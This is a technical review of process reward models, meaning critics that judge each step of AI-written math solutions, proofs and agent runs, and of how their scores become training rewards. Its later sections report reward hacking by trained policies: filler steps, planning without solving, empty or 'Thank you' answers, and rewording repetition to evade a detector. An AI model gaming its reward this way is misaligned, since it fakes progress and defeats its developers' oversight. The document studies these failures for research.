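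GenPRM uses continuations to estimate the policy's success rate before and after a step, and labels the step correct if the rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. Suppose the step "that is 7" cuts the policy's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.40. The ratio is 0.44, so the step is labeled incorrect, although its usual hard label would probably be 1 (correct). This rule raised GenPRM's F1 from 73.2 to 75.2. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 instead gave an F1 of 72.3, perhaps because the estimated success rate often dips by chance after a sound step.

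QwQ-32B, GenPRM's teacher, scores 83.7 on ProcessBench when simply asked to find the errors. With a single attempt, GenPRM scores 75.2 at 7 billion parameters and 77.6 at 32 billion. Even with eight attempts, the larger version scores only 82.6. GenPRM therefore retains most of its teacher's skill in a smaller model but doesn't surpass it.

StepWiser trains its critic by reinforcement learning instead. The critic writes an analysis and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the step's label and 0 if it doesn't. The labels come from sampled continuations. Xiong and colleagues used GRPO, sampling four judgements of each step. The training makes analyses that lead to the right verdict more likely, without needing a stronger model to write examples of them.

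Their best 7-billion-parameter critic scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a scoring critic trained on the same labels. To separate the causes, they also trained a critic by reinforcement learning that gave its verdict without an analysis. With another version of the labels, the results were:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
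| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of both the small and the larger critic by 10 to 12 points. Writing an analysis added only 2 points for the small critic but nearly 13 for the larger one, which suggests that a critic must already reason fairly well to benefit much from it.

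Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the small critic to imitate a fixed set of analyses that had led to the right verdict. It scored only 23.1, and they concluded that imitation isn't enough. GenPRM's results suggest that this isn't true in general. The teacher probably explains the difference, since GenPRM learned from a much stronger reasoning model, and its starting model had already learned from one too.

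Reinforcement learning caused two problems. Early in training, the critic's outputs soon varied so little that all four judgements of a step usually agreed, which makes every advantage zero. Training stalled after about 200 updates until Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The critic also learned to label most steps correct if correct steps were in the majority. Without equal numbers of both labels, the larger critic's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

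StepWiser leads the scoring critic by 22 points in finding errors, but by less than 2 points in correct answers when the critics help a policy solve problems. Xiong and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter policy write one step at a time and try again, up to five times, whenever the critic rejected a step. Average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.4% with no critic to 61.5% with the scoring critic and 63.2% with StepWiser. They also fine-tuned the policy on the correct solutions that the critic rated highest, which raised its accuracy to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected solutions by final answer alone. Neither experiment used the step verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

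### Learning from final answers alone

TIPS trains its critic without step labels. The critic reads a whole solution, writes an analysis, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if this verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the step labels were. GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so a correct verdict also makes the analysis and step labels that came with it more likely. If checking the steps carefully leads to better verdicts, training should make careful checking more common.

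In TIPS, Fan and colleagues trained critics on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, and a version without long reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7. Xiong and colleagues had earlier concluded that a critic learns far more from step labels than from outcomes, because StepWiser scored 61.9 and a critic trained on outcomes scored 43.9. The TIPS result makes that conclusion hard to defend as a general claim, though its starting models are newer and were already about as good as the finished StepWiser.

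Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that the analysis must contain information about the steps. In simplified form, it is

information about the steps ≥ U − E − C

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the critic writes anything, E is the most uncertainty about the outcome that is possible given the critic's error rate, and C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with every correct step label. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose U is 1 bit, C is 0.1 bits, and the critic misjudges 10% of answers, which makes E 0.47 bits. The critic's analysis then contains at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

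A critic could satisfy this bound without finding the mistake, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. The outcome is either right or wrong, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit, while identifying the first error among eight equally likely steps takes 3 bits.

The experiments are better evidence that the critic learns to find errors. TIPS barely changed how well the reasoning model solved competition problems, and the other model did no better on one contest and slightly worse on another. When Fan and colleagues instead trained that other model directly to solve problems, it got no better at locating errors. Without the written analysis, the step score rose by only 0.7 points and the verdicts on final answers got worse.

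A critic doesn't always learn to judge steps. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging final answers, but its step labels improved only briefly before getting worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without working out where. A model of the same size that had first learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions got better at judging both final answers and steps.

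The gains were also smaller for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many turns. TIPS improved the accuracy of locating an agent's first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent may fail because it never ran a necessary search. In that case, no single step is clearly wrong, and knowing the outcome helps little in judging the steps.

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to a single 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves a problem and critiques each of its steps as it goes. They first fine-tuned it on about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the critiques only if the last one judged the final answer correctly. They applied this reward only to the critique tokens, because the model could otherwise have earned it by writing solutions that were obviously wrong and therefore easy to judge.

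Training with a critique reward raised the share of wrong steps that the model caught from 31.1% after fine-tuning to 57.3%, measured against labels from GPT-5-mini. Training without that reward left the share at 31.6%. The model solved problems equally well with its critiques switched off, which suggests that it made little use of them. When Xu and colleagues also used the critiques as step rewards for the solutions, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points. They did not consider this a robust gain.

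### Invented errors

Reinforcement learning made the critic better at catching errors, but it also made it reject more correct steps. The share of correct steps it accepted fell from 94.3% to 85.1%. Because most steps are correct, even a modest rate of false alarms produces many of them. By GPT-5-mini's labels, more than half of the steps the critic flagged on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, were correct (7,612, compared with 7,082 wrong ones).

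GPT-5-mini itself tends to label too many steps wrong. It flagged 19% of steps, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, flagged only 10% of the same steps. By Claude's labels, nearly three quarters of the steps the critic flagged were correct. The critic's balanced F1 hardly reflects this, at 71.0 with one set of labels and 71.4 with the other, because it gives equal weight to correct and incorrect steps, however rare the incorrect ones are.

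Long solutions make the problem worse. The AIME solutions had about 250 steps each. If its mistakes were independent, even a critic that accepted 99% of correct steps would reject at least one step in 92% of flawless solutions of that length.

A critic can also label a step correctly for the wrong reason. Two annotators checked 60 of TIPS's judgements, all made by the weaker of the two critics. It located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but its explanation was wrong in nine of those. Rewarding only the verdict does not correct such explanations, so some critics of mathematical proofs are trained with another model that checks whether the errors they report are real.

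## How accurately do critics label steps?

A critic's accuracy is measured by both the share of right steps it passes and the share of wrong steps it catches. Neither rate is enough alone, since a critic that passes every step scores 100% on the right steps while catching none of the wrong ones.

Suppose a critic passes 90% of right steps and flags 70% of wrong ones. In 100 steps, 10 of them wrong, it flags 7 wrong steps and 9 right ones, so only 44% of its flags are correct. This share is the critic's precision, and the 70% is its recall. If 50 of the steps were wrong, the same critic would flag 35 wrong steps and 5 right ones, for a precision of 88%. Precision therefore falls as a policy makes fewer mistakes, even if the critic judges right and wrong steps as well as before.

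Plain accuracy also depends on how common mistakes are. This critic labels 88 of the 100 steps correctly, while one that passes everything gets 90. Most benchmarks therefore average the two rates. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary mean, here 80%. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean, is slightly lower:

balanced F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.79

When a critic is much more accurate on correct steps than on incorrect ones, or the reverse, the harmonic mean (balanced F1) is lower than the arithmetic mean (balanced accuracy). For example, a critic that passes every step has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of 0.

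A critic's score also depends on the task. If the example critic's errors are independent, it passes a flawless ten-step solution only 35% of the time (0.9^10). If only step 5 is wrong, it identifies the first error 46% of the time, because it must pass four correct steps and then flag the fifth. On solutions like these, its balanced F1 would be 79 for steps but only 40 for first-error identification. It would reject the flawed solution 88% of the time, because a flag on any step is enough. Real critics' errors tend to cluster in hard solutions, so the gaps between these scores are usually smaller, but a score on one task can't be compared with a score on another.

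### The first benchmarks

ProcessBench, from 2024, tests whether critics can find the first error in solutions to problems from four sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiads. Nearly all of the problems have a short final answer, and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts only about a tenth as open-ended. PRMBench, from 2025, has a label for every step, but its errors are artificial. A language model inserted mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results.

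Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected critics' scores on both benchmarks in *GPRM*. The benchmarks use different metrics, so only the critics' rankings can be compared across columns.

| Critic | ProcessBench (balanced F1) | PRMBench (overall score) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion | 74.3 | 67.4 |
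| GPRM, 14 billion | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |

The GPRM paper reports that its critic leads strong baselines by 5.4 points on ProcessBench, but in the paper's own table GenPRM is only 1.5 points behind GPRM and o1-mini is 12 points ahead. GPRM beats o1-mini on PRMBench, where the errors are planted rather than made naturally by a model as in ProcessBench, so a critic that is better at finding one kind of error isn't always better at finding the other.

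When GPRM judges a step, it is given the steps that follow and its own verdicts on the steps before. Including the later steps reduced the share of cases in which the critic named the wrong step as the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it no longer labeled exploratory detours as errors.

Early critics were also weaker on hard problems than their average scores suggest. On Omni-MATH, the Math-Shepherd critic found the first error in 14% of flawed solutions, and o1-mini found it in 75%. For comparison, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that someone who knew a solution was flawed and guessed the first error from position alone would be right about 20% of the time.

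These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since even the small TIPS critic comes close to o1-mini's result on ProcessBench.

### Hard2Verify

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues published a much harder benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained, and 78.5% of the solutions answered open-ended questions. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, had the official solutions and labelled every step. The labelling took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review.

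A step is labelled right only if it is both true and sufficiently justified, and any step that builds on a mistake is labelled wrong. By this standard, 58% of the steps are right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

They tested 29 critics, including these:

| Critic | Steps: balanced accuracy | Steps: balanced F1 | First error: balanced accuracy | First error: balanced F1 |
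|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 83.1 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 24.7 | 52.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 18.4 | 49.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 for first-error identification on ProcessBench, more than twice its 37.3 here. Part of the drop may come from the stricter standard, because training on short-answer problems does little to teach a critic to reject steps that are true but poorly justified. Pandit and colleagues describe 37.3 as well below random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline is too high, because a guesser would have to pick the exact step in solutions that average more than nine steps.

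Weak critics failed by marking nearly everything as correct. The underlying rates can be calculated from the two averages in the table. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 14% of wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in about 1% of the flawed solutions, even though it scores a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an identity at a single point and then claimed that it held in general. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, marked the step as correct without mentioning the gap in the proof.

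A critic's accuracy also depends on how it is prompted. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 70.6 when it was asked directly for the first wrong step, and 76.7 when it labelled every step and the first one it marked wrong was taken as its answer. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Labelling every step probably forces a closer reading, which helps only critics that can use it.

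More computation helped when the critic used it to reason for longer. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely changed its score, because a vote removes random slips but can't catch an error that most of the judgements miss.

The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low rate may reflect harder errors rather than blindness to its own. Two other papers give clearer evidence that models overlook their own mistakes. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing research-level proofs, reports that a model often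 missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate call. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound, finds the same weakness in some of the strongest critics it evaluated.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that a model judged correctly in its own solution with the share it had written correctly. The first share was higher on most problems, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a low bar, though, because a critic that passed every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, making its two shares equal.

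### Judging whole proofs in 2026

Studies from 2026 mostly test whether a critic correctly accepts or rejects a complete proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on expert-graded olympiad-level proofs, without showing the models a reference solution. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

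Scores are much lower on the 888 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Experts marked the error that invalidates a proof rather than simply the first error, because model-written proofs often contain small mistakes that are easy to repair. Kong and colleagues also checked whether a critic's explanation matched the experts'.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs rejected, with a sound explanation (%) |
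|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy here is 71.5%, about 16 points below its result on the olympiad proofs. The mathematics is more advanced, and the way the proofs were selected also affects the scores. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller critic's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the scores apply to plausible, borderline proofs and not typical ones.

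About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with an explanation that didn't match the experts' analysis. When it rejected valid proofs, it was too strict in 94 of 95 cases, for example by treating a conventional omission as a gap. Using its labels as rewards would therefore often penalize sound work. Claude Opus 4.8 passes most flawed proofs, so its labels would often reward unsound work.

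Models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 models on a small set of 31 problems. The correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some of the best writers rejected too many correct proofs.

#### Consistency and prompts

A critic can also give different verdicts on the same proof. Naik and colleagues had each model judge the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The smaller models were up to 25% less consistent than the frontier ones, a much wider gap than in accuracy. If the verdicts served as rewards, two equally good proofs could receive different rewards by chance.

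Changing the prompt had a larger effect. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made models reject many valid proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. The smaller models also tended to fill in a missing argument themselves and then pass the proof. One of the new prompts uses this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair needs any real change.

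With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120B found all but a handful of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest single prompt found 108. Used alone, these prompts rejected up to 37% of valid proofs, so Naik and colleagues built a second set of 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight of them did. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which its verdicts always matched from 76.8% to 92.0%. Repeating the same question had helped little on Hard2Verify, so the gain probably comes from asking different questions.

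*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave LLM judges a reference solution, which makes judging easier, and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with human grades on 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the humans on 85.5% of the proofs, and gpt-oss-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of the cost. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the humans on 71.5%.

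Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. Humans had failed about one in four of the proofs that a majority of the judges passed, and one in seven of those that all three passed. But requiring all three to agree also rejected more good proofs. It passed 78% of the proofs that humans had passed, compared with 91% for the majority vote.

#### Proofs with planted errors

Some researchers plant errors so that they can control exactly what is wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors designed to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Models then graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises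 large disagreements most.

Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. In one comparison with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few.

GPT-5.5 did better in *Theoria* (2026), where it read each of 95 machine-made flawed proofs as a whole and caught 83% of them. It missed 12 of the 32 proofs that relied on a hidden premise. A structured method that judges each small rewrite of the argument missed only 3 of those 32 and caught 95% overall. Every proof was flawed, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

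### Splitting the work of checking

Structured checking of this kind has become the main way to get better results from a given model. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) borrows only the structure of a formal proof, which a computer can check because every part states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. The paper keeps proofs in ordinary language because translating research mathematics into a formal language is often impractical.

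Their method has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The rewrite also records which blocks rely on which others, and no chain of reliance may be circular.
2. The model checks each block separately, taking the conclusions of the blocks it relies on as given.
3. A further call reads all the error reports, discards trivial complaints and gives a verdict.
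4. The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad solution, an early proposition shows that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma wrongly treats this as proof that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. This error is easy to miss in a long proof, but a block puts the proposition next to the lemma that misuses it. If the blocks are kept short, a longer proof needs more checks, but each check is no harder.

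Barkallah and colleagues compared the block method with asking the same model to judge the original proof. On Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found around 90% of wrong steps, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. They then collected 100 mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later corrected a specific error. The block method did better again, but even with eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Both also reported several other errors per paper. Some may be real mistakes that the authors never announced, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

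The cleanest comparison uses 16 attempts at research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians refereed proofs by AI systems. A predicted error counted only if the critic gave the right reason for it. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the block method found 66% of the referees' 24 errors and direct judging found 54%, with about the same precision (77% and 76%). The difference is only about three errors. The block method also depends on a faithful rewrite, since a model could fix or introduce an error while translating.

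*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces OSVerify, which uses one call to search the proof and its parts for possible errors, and further calls to decide whether each proposed error is real and serious. Judging a proposed error was easier than judging a whole proof. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole research-level solutions, it ranked a random flawed one as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time. The corresponding figure for individual proposed errors was 90%.

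They measure success by how many solutions an expert must read to find a valid one:

reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) ÷ (p(1 − m))

Here p is the share of candidates that are valid, r is the share of flawed candidates that the critic rejects, and m is the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. On solutions to First Proof problems, with m held to at most 5%, voting rejected 35.9% of flawed solutions and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. If 1% of candidates were valid and m were exactly 5%, the formula implies that an expert would read about 68 solutions per valid one with voting and 45 with OSVerify. So when valid solutions are rare, a critic that sounds accurate can still leave an expert with dozens of flawed ones for each valid one. Both rejection rates are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data.

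Most of these scores come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Nie and colleagues report individual cases from late 2026. OSVerify, running on frontier models, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined, each presenting a solution to a central mathematical problem. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results held after correction. In a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, OSVerify found an error that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. These cases are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that direct review by very strong models still misses real mistakes in research proofs.

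### Code, agents and science

Outside mathematics, much of the evidence concerns agents, and critics are considerably worse at locating agents' mistakes than mathematical ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested critics on 311 agent runs, each with an error planted at a known step. GPT-4.1 named that step in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. With the benchmark's own prompt, which also asks for the agent at fault and the type of error, both fell to about 51%. When the critics were wrong, they mostly named a later step, typically eight steps after the error, so they often picked a consequence of the error instead of the error.

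Natural failures seem even harder to label. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 located the failing step in 38.8% of one set of runs and 18.9% of another, and a search that traced dependencies between steps raised this to 46.0% and 29.1%. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs. The models that gave a valid answer all agreed in only about half of the runs. A quarter of the runs had no majority answer and were sent to people to decide.

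Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such labels identify the causes of failure. They restarted coding agents from different points in failed attempts at software tasks and measured how often each restart succeeded. For 66% of the steps that four frontier judges had labelled as mistakes, the chance of success did not drop at that step. One of the two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and the other in all 10. These labels may still be correct, since an agent can make a real mistake and recover from it. But in this setting correctness labels are a poor guide to how a step changes the chance of success, and a reward based on them would often penalize steps that did not lower it.

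Labeling an agent's steps also requires knowledge that labeling mathematics doesn't. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) classified 65 errors made by a critic for agents that operate computer programs. In 41.5% of them, the critic lacked knowledge of the right menu, setting or syntax, and in another 23.1%, it misread the screen or the effect of a click.

There is less evidence on how accurately critics label steps in scientific arguments. The flawed proofs in *Theoria* span 15 fields, including physics, biology and economics, but a machine inserted the errors. Finding them is a different task from judging whether an experiment supports a conclusion.

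### How reliable are the human labels?

All of these scores treat human judgement as correct, but experts sometimes disagree with each other. Ospanov and colleagues' two annotators gave the same grade to 58% of solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Right-or-wrong grading is more reliable, and the same paper cites about 90% agreement for competitions that use it. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 First Proof solutions, but only 16 were left after they dropped those from one error-ridden AI system and all those on which the referees disagreed.

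Some disagreements between critics and human experts have no clear answer. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a critic that rejected a proof for dividing by numbers that could be zero under the stated definition. A human expert had accepted the proof because people in that field normally assume the numbers are positive. Whether the critic was wrong depends on whether the proof should be held to the stated definition or the field's convention.

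If two experts agree on 90% of right-or-wrong decisions and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 5% of the time. A perfect critic would then match either expert's labels about 95% of the time. Expert errors at that rate could make it hard to rank the best critics on easy problems, but they explain little of the shortfall for critics that miss a quarter or more of flawed proofs.

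## How does a step label change the policy?

A critic scores each step, but a policy update needs an advantage for each token. Researchers have to choose a rule for converting scores into advantages, and a bad rule can ruin the policy even when most of the labels are right.

Suppose a critic scores the four steps of the wrong solution to the pen problem 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The standard rule in reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, because an early step influences everything that follows. Another rule credits each step with the lowest score from that point on, and gives nothing to steps after the worst one.

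| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 12. | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2. The change is 20 minus 12. | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 3. That is 7. | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4. The answer is $7. | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each credit and applies the result to the tokens in the step.

Under the sum, step 1 of the wrong solution gets a credit of 2.5. If the policy adds four filler steps that score 0.9 each, the credit rises to 6.1. That is more than step 1 would get in a correct four-step solution that scores 0.95 on every step, which is 3.8, or 4.8 with a bonus of 1 for the right answer. Under the minimum, step 1 gets 0.1 in the wrong solution, with or without the filler, and 0.95 in the correct one.

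### Adding up the scores

Padding of this kind appears in real training. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the sum of a PRM's scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The policy began to write many very short steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One solution ended with lines such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing" and received a total reward of 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

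The critic gave these lines low scores, 0.12 and 0.13, but when step scores are summed, any score above zero adds to the reward. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the data, while training on the answer check alone raised it to 30.6%. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, delayed the drop but did not prevent it. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

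Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the pen solution's rewards would be 0, 0, −0.7 and −0.1, and filler scored at 0.9 would earn nothing. "Delta" rewards a step with its own score minus the next step's score. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from a step onward, the later steps' scores cancel, so the step's credit is its own score plus the answer reward. The last step gets only the answer reward.

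Both repairs together gave 31.4%, less than a percentage point above the answer check alone. With random sampling instead of always taking the most likely token, the difference was similar (28.2% against 27.1%). So the repairs removed the harm, but the critic added little in this experiment.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself for most of this reward hacking, which means that the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. They point out that researchers who use a critic to rank finished solutions often judge each solution by its worst step, and argue that training should do the same. In their method, PURE, the credit for step *t* of a solution with *n* steps is

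credit = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

where *r* is a step's score and *w* is the worst step. Everything up to the worst step shares its score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get zero.

Giving zero credit to steps after the lowest-scoring one makes more sense than the pen example suggests, because PURE's critic gives faulty steps negative scores. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the pen scores become 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and 0.4. The minimum credits the first three steps with −0.8 and the last with 0, so it discourages the steps leading to the mistake and neither encourages nor discourages copying the answer. The sum credits the four steps with 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.4. Before the baseline is subtracted, the last step's positive credit encourages the policy to copy the wrong answer.

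In practice, PURE doesn't compute an exact minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

new reward = r_i × exp(−r_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(−r_j ÷ T)

The usual summing code can then run unchanged. T controls how closely the result follows the minimum. With the original pen scores and the paper's setting of T = 0.1, step 1 gets a credit of 0.102, and adding four filler steps raises it only to 0.103.

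Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on PRM800K that scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, far below current critics. They then used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, training a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the policy's average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training collapsed even when a tenth of the problems also had an answer check. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, with or without the answer checks.

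The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems. All the runs that use the critic use the minimum.

| Policy | Before training | Answer check only | Critic only | Critic, plus answer check on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

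Training with the critic alone worked about as well as training with the answer check. On one of the test sets, the runs with a critic reached the answer check's accuracy in about 30% as many updates, although each update needs extra computation to run the critic.

Adding checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems improved all three policies. The largest result is the mixed reward's 5-point lead over the answer check on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but this lead is uncertain because 4.5 of the points come from AMC23, a test set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% with the mixed reward and 60% with the answer check. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which matters a good deal for the critic-only runs because finding that checkpoint requires problems with known answers.

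It matters because every critic-only run eventually went wrong. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critic's reward kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- **Thinking without solving.** The policy wrote plans such as "apply known identities" and never carried them out. The critic scored planning steps higher than calculations, and the sum widened the gap.
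- **One enormous step.** The critic treated each blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. This happened with a baseline that penalised solutions for having more steps.
- **No solution at all.** The policy answered "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. This was the usual end of the critic-only runs.

They explain the empty answers by the fact that a scoring PRM doesn't receive later text, so it gives a harmless opening line the same score whether or not anything follows. The minimum may also favor near-empty answers, because every further step is another chance of a low score. The checked answers removed the hacking in the main runs, since "Thank you" never matches the answer key.

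They didn't make training safe in general. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the critic's rewards doubled, training collapsed at update 365. Wrong solutions had long been repetitive without doing much harm, but at update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to appear among those the answer checker accepted. Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these solutions caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but the evidence comes from one run with an unusual setting.

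The policy was earning reward for repeating itself, so the researchers added a program that detected repeated text and withdrew the reward. The policy then repeated itself in different words, which the program missed. The critic hadn't learned to penalise repetition because its training data, PRM800K, contains no examples of it.

### Paying only for changes in the score

Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered the same problem long before language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retell a well-known case in which a program was being trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for moving closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

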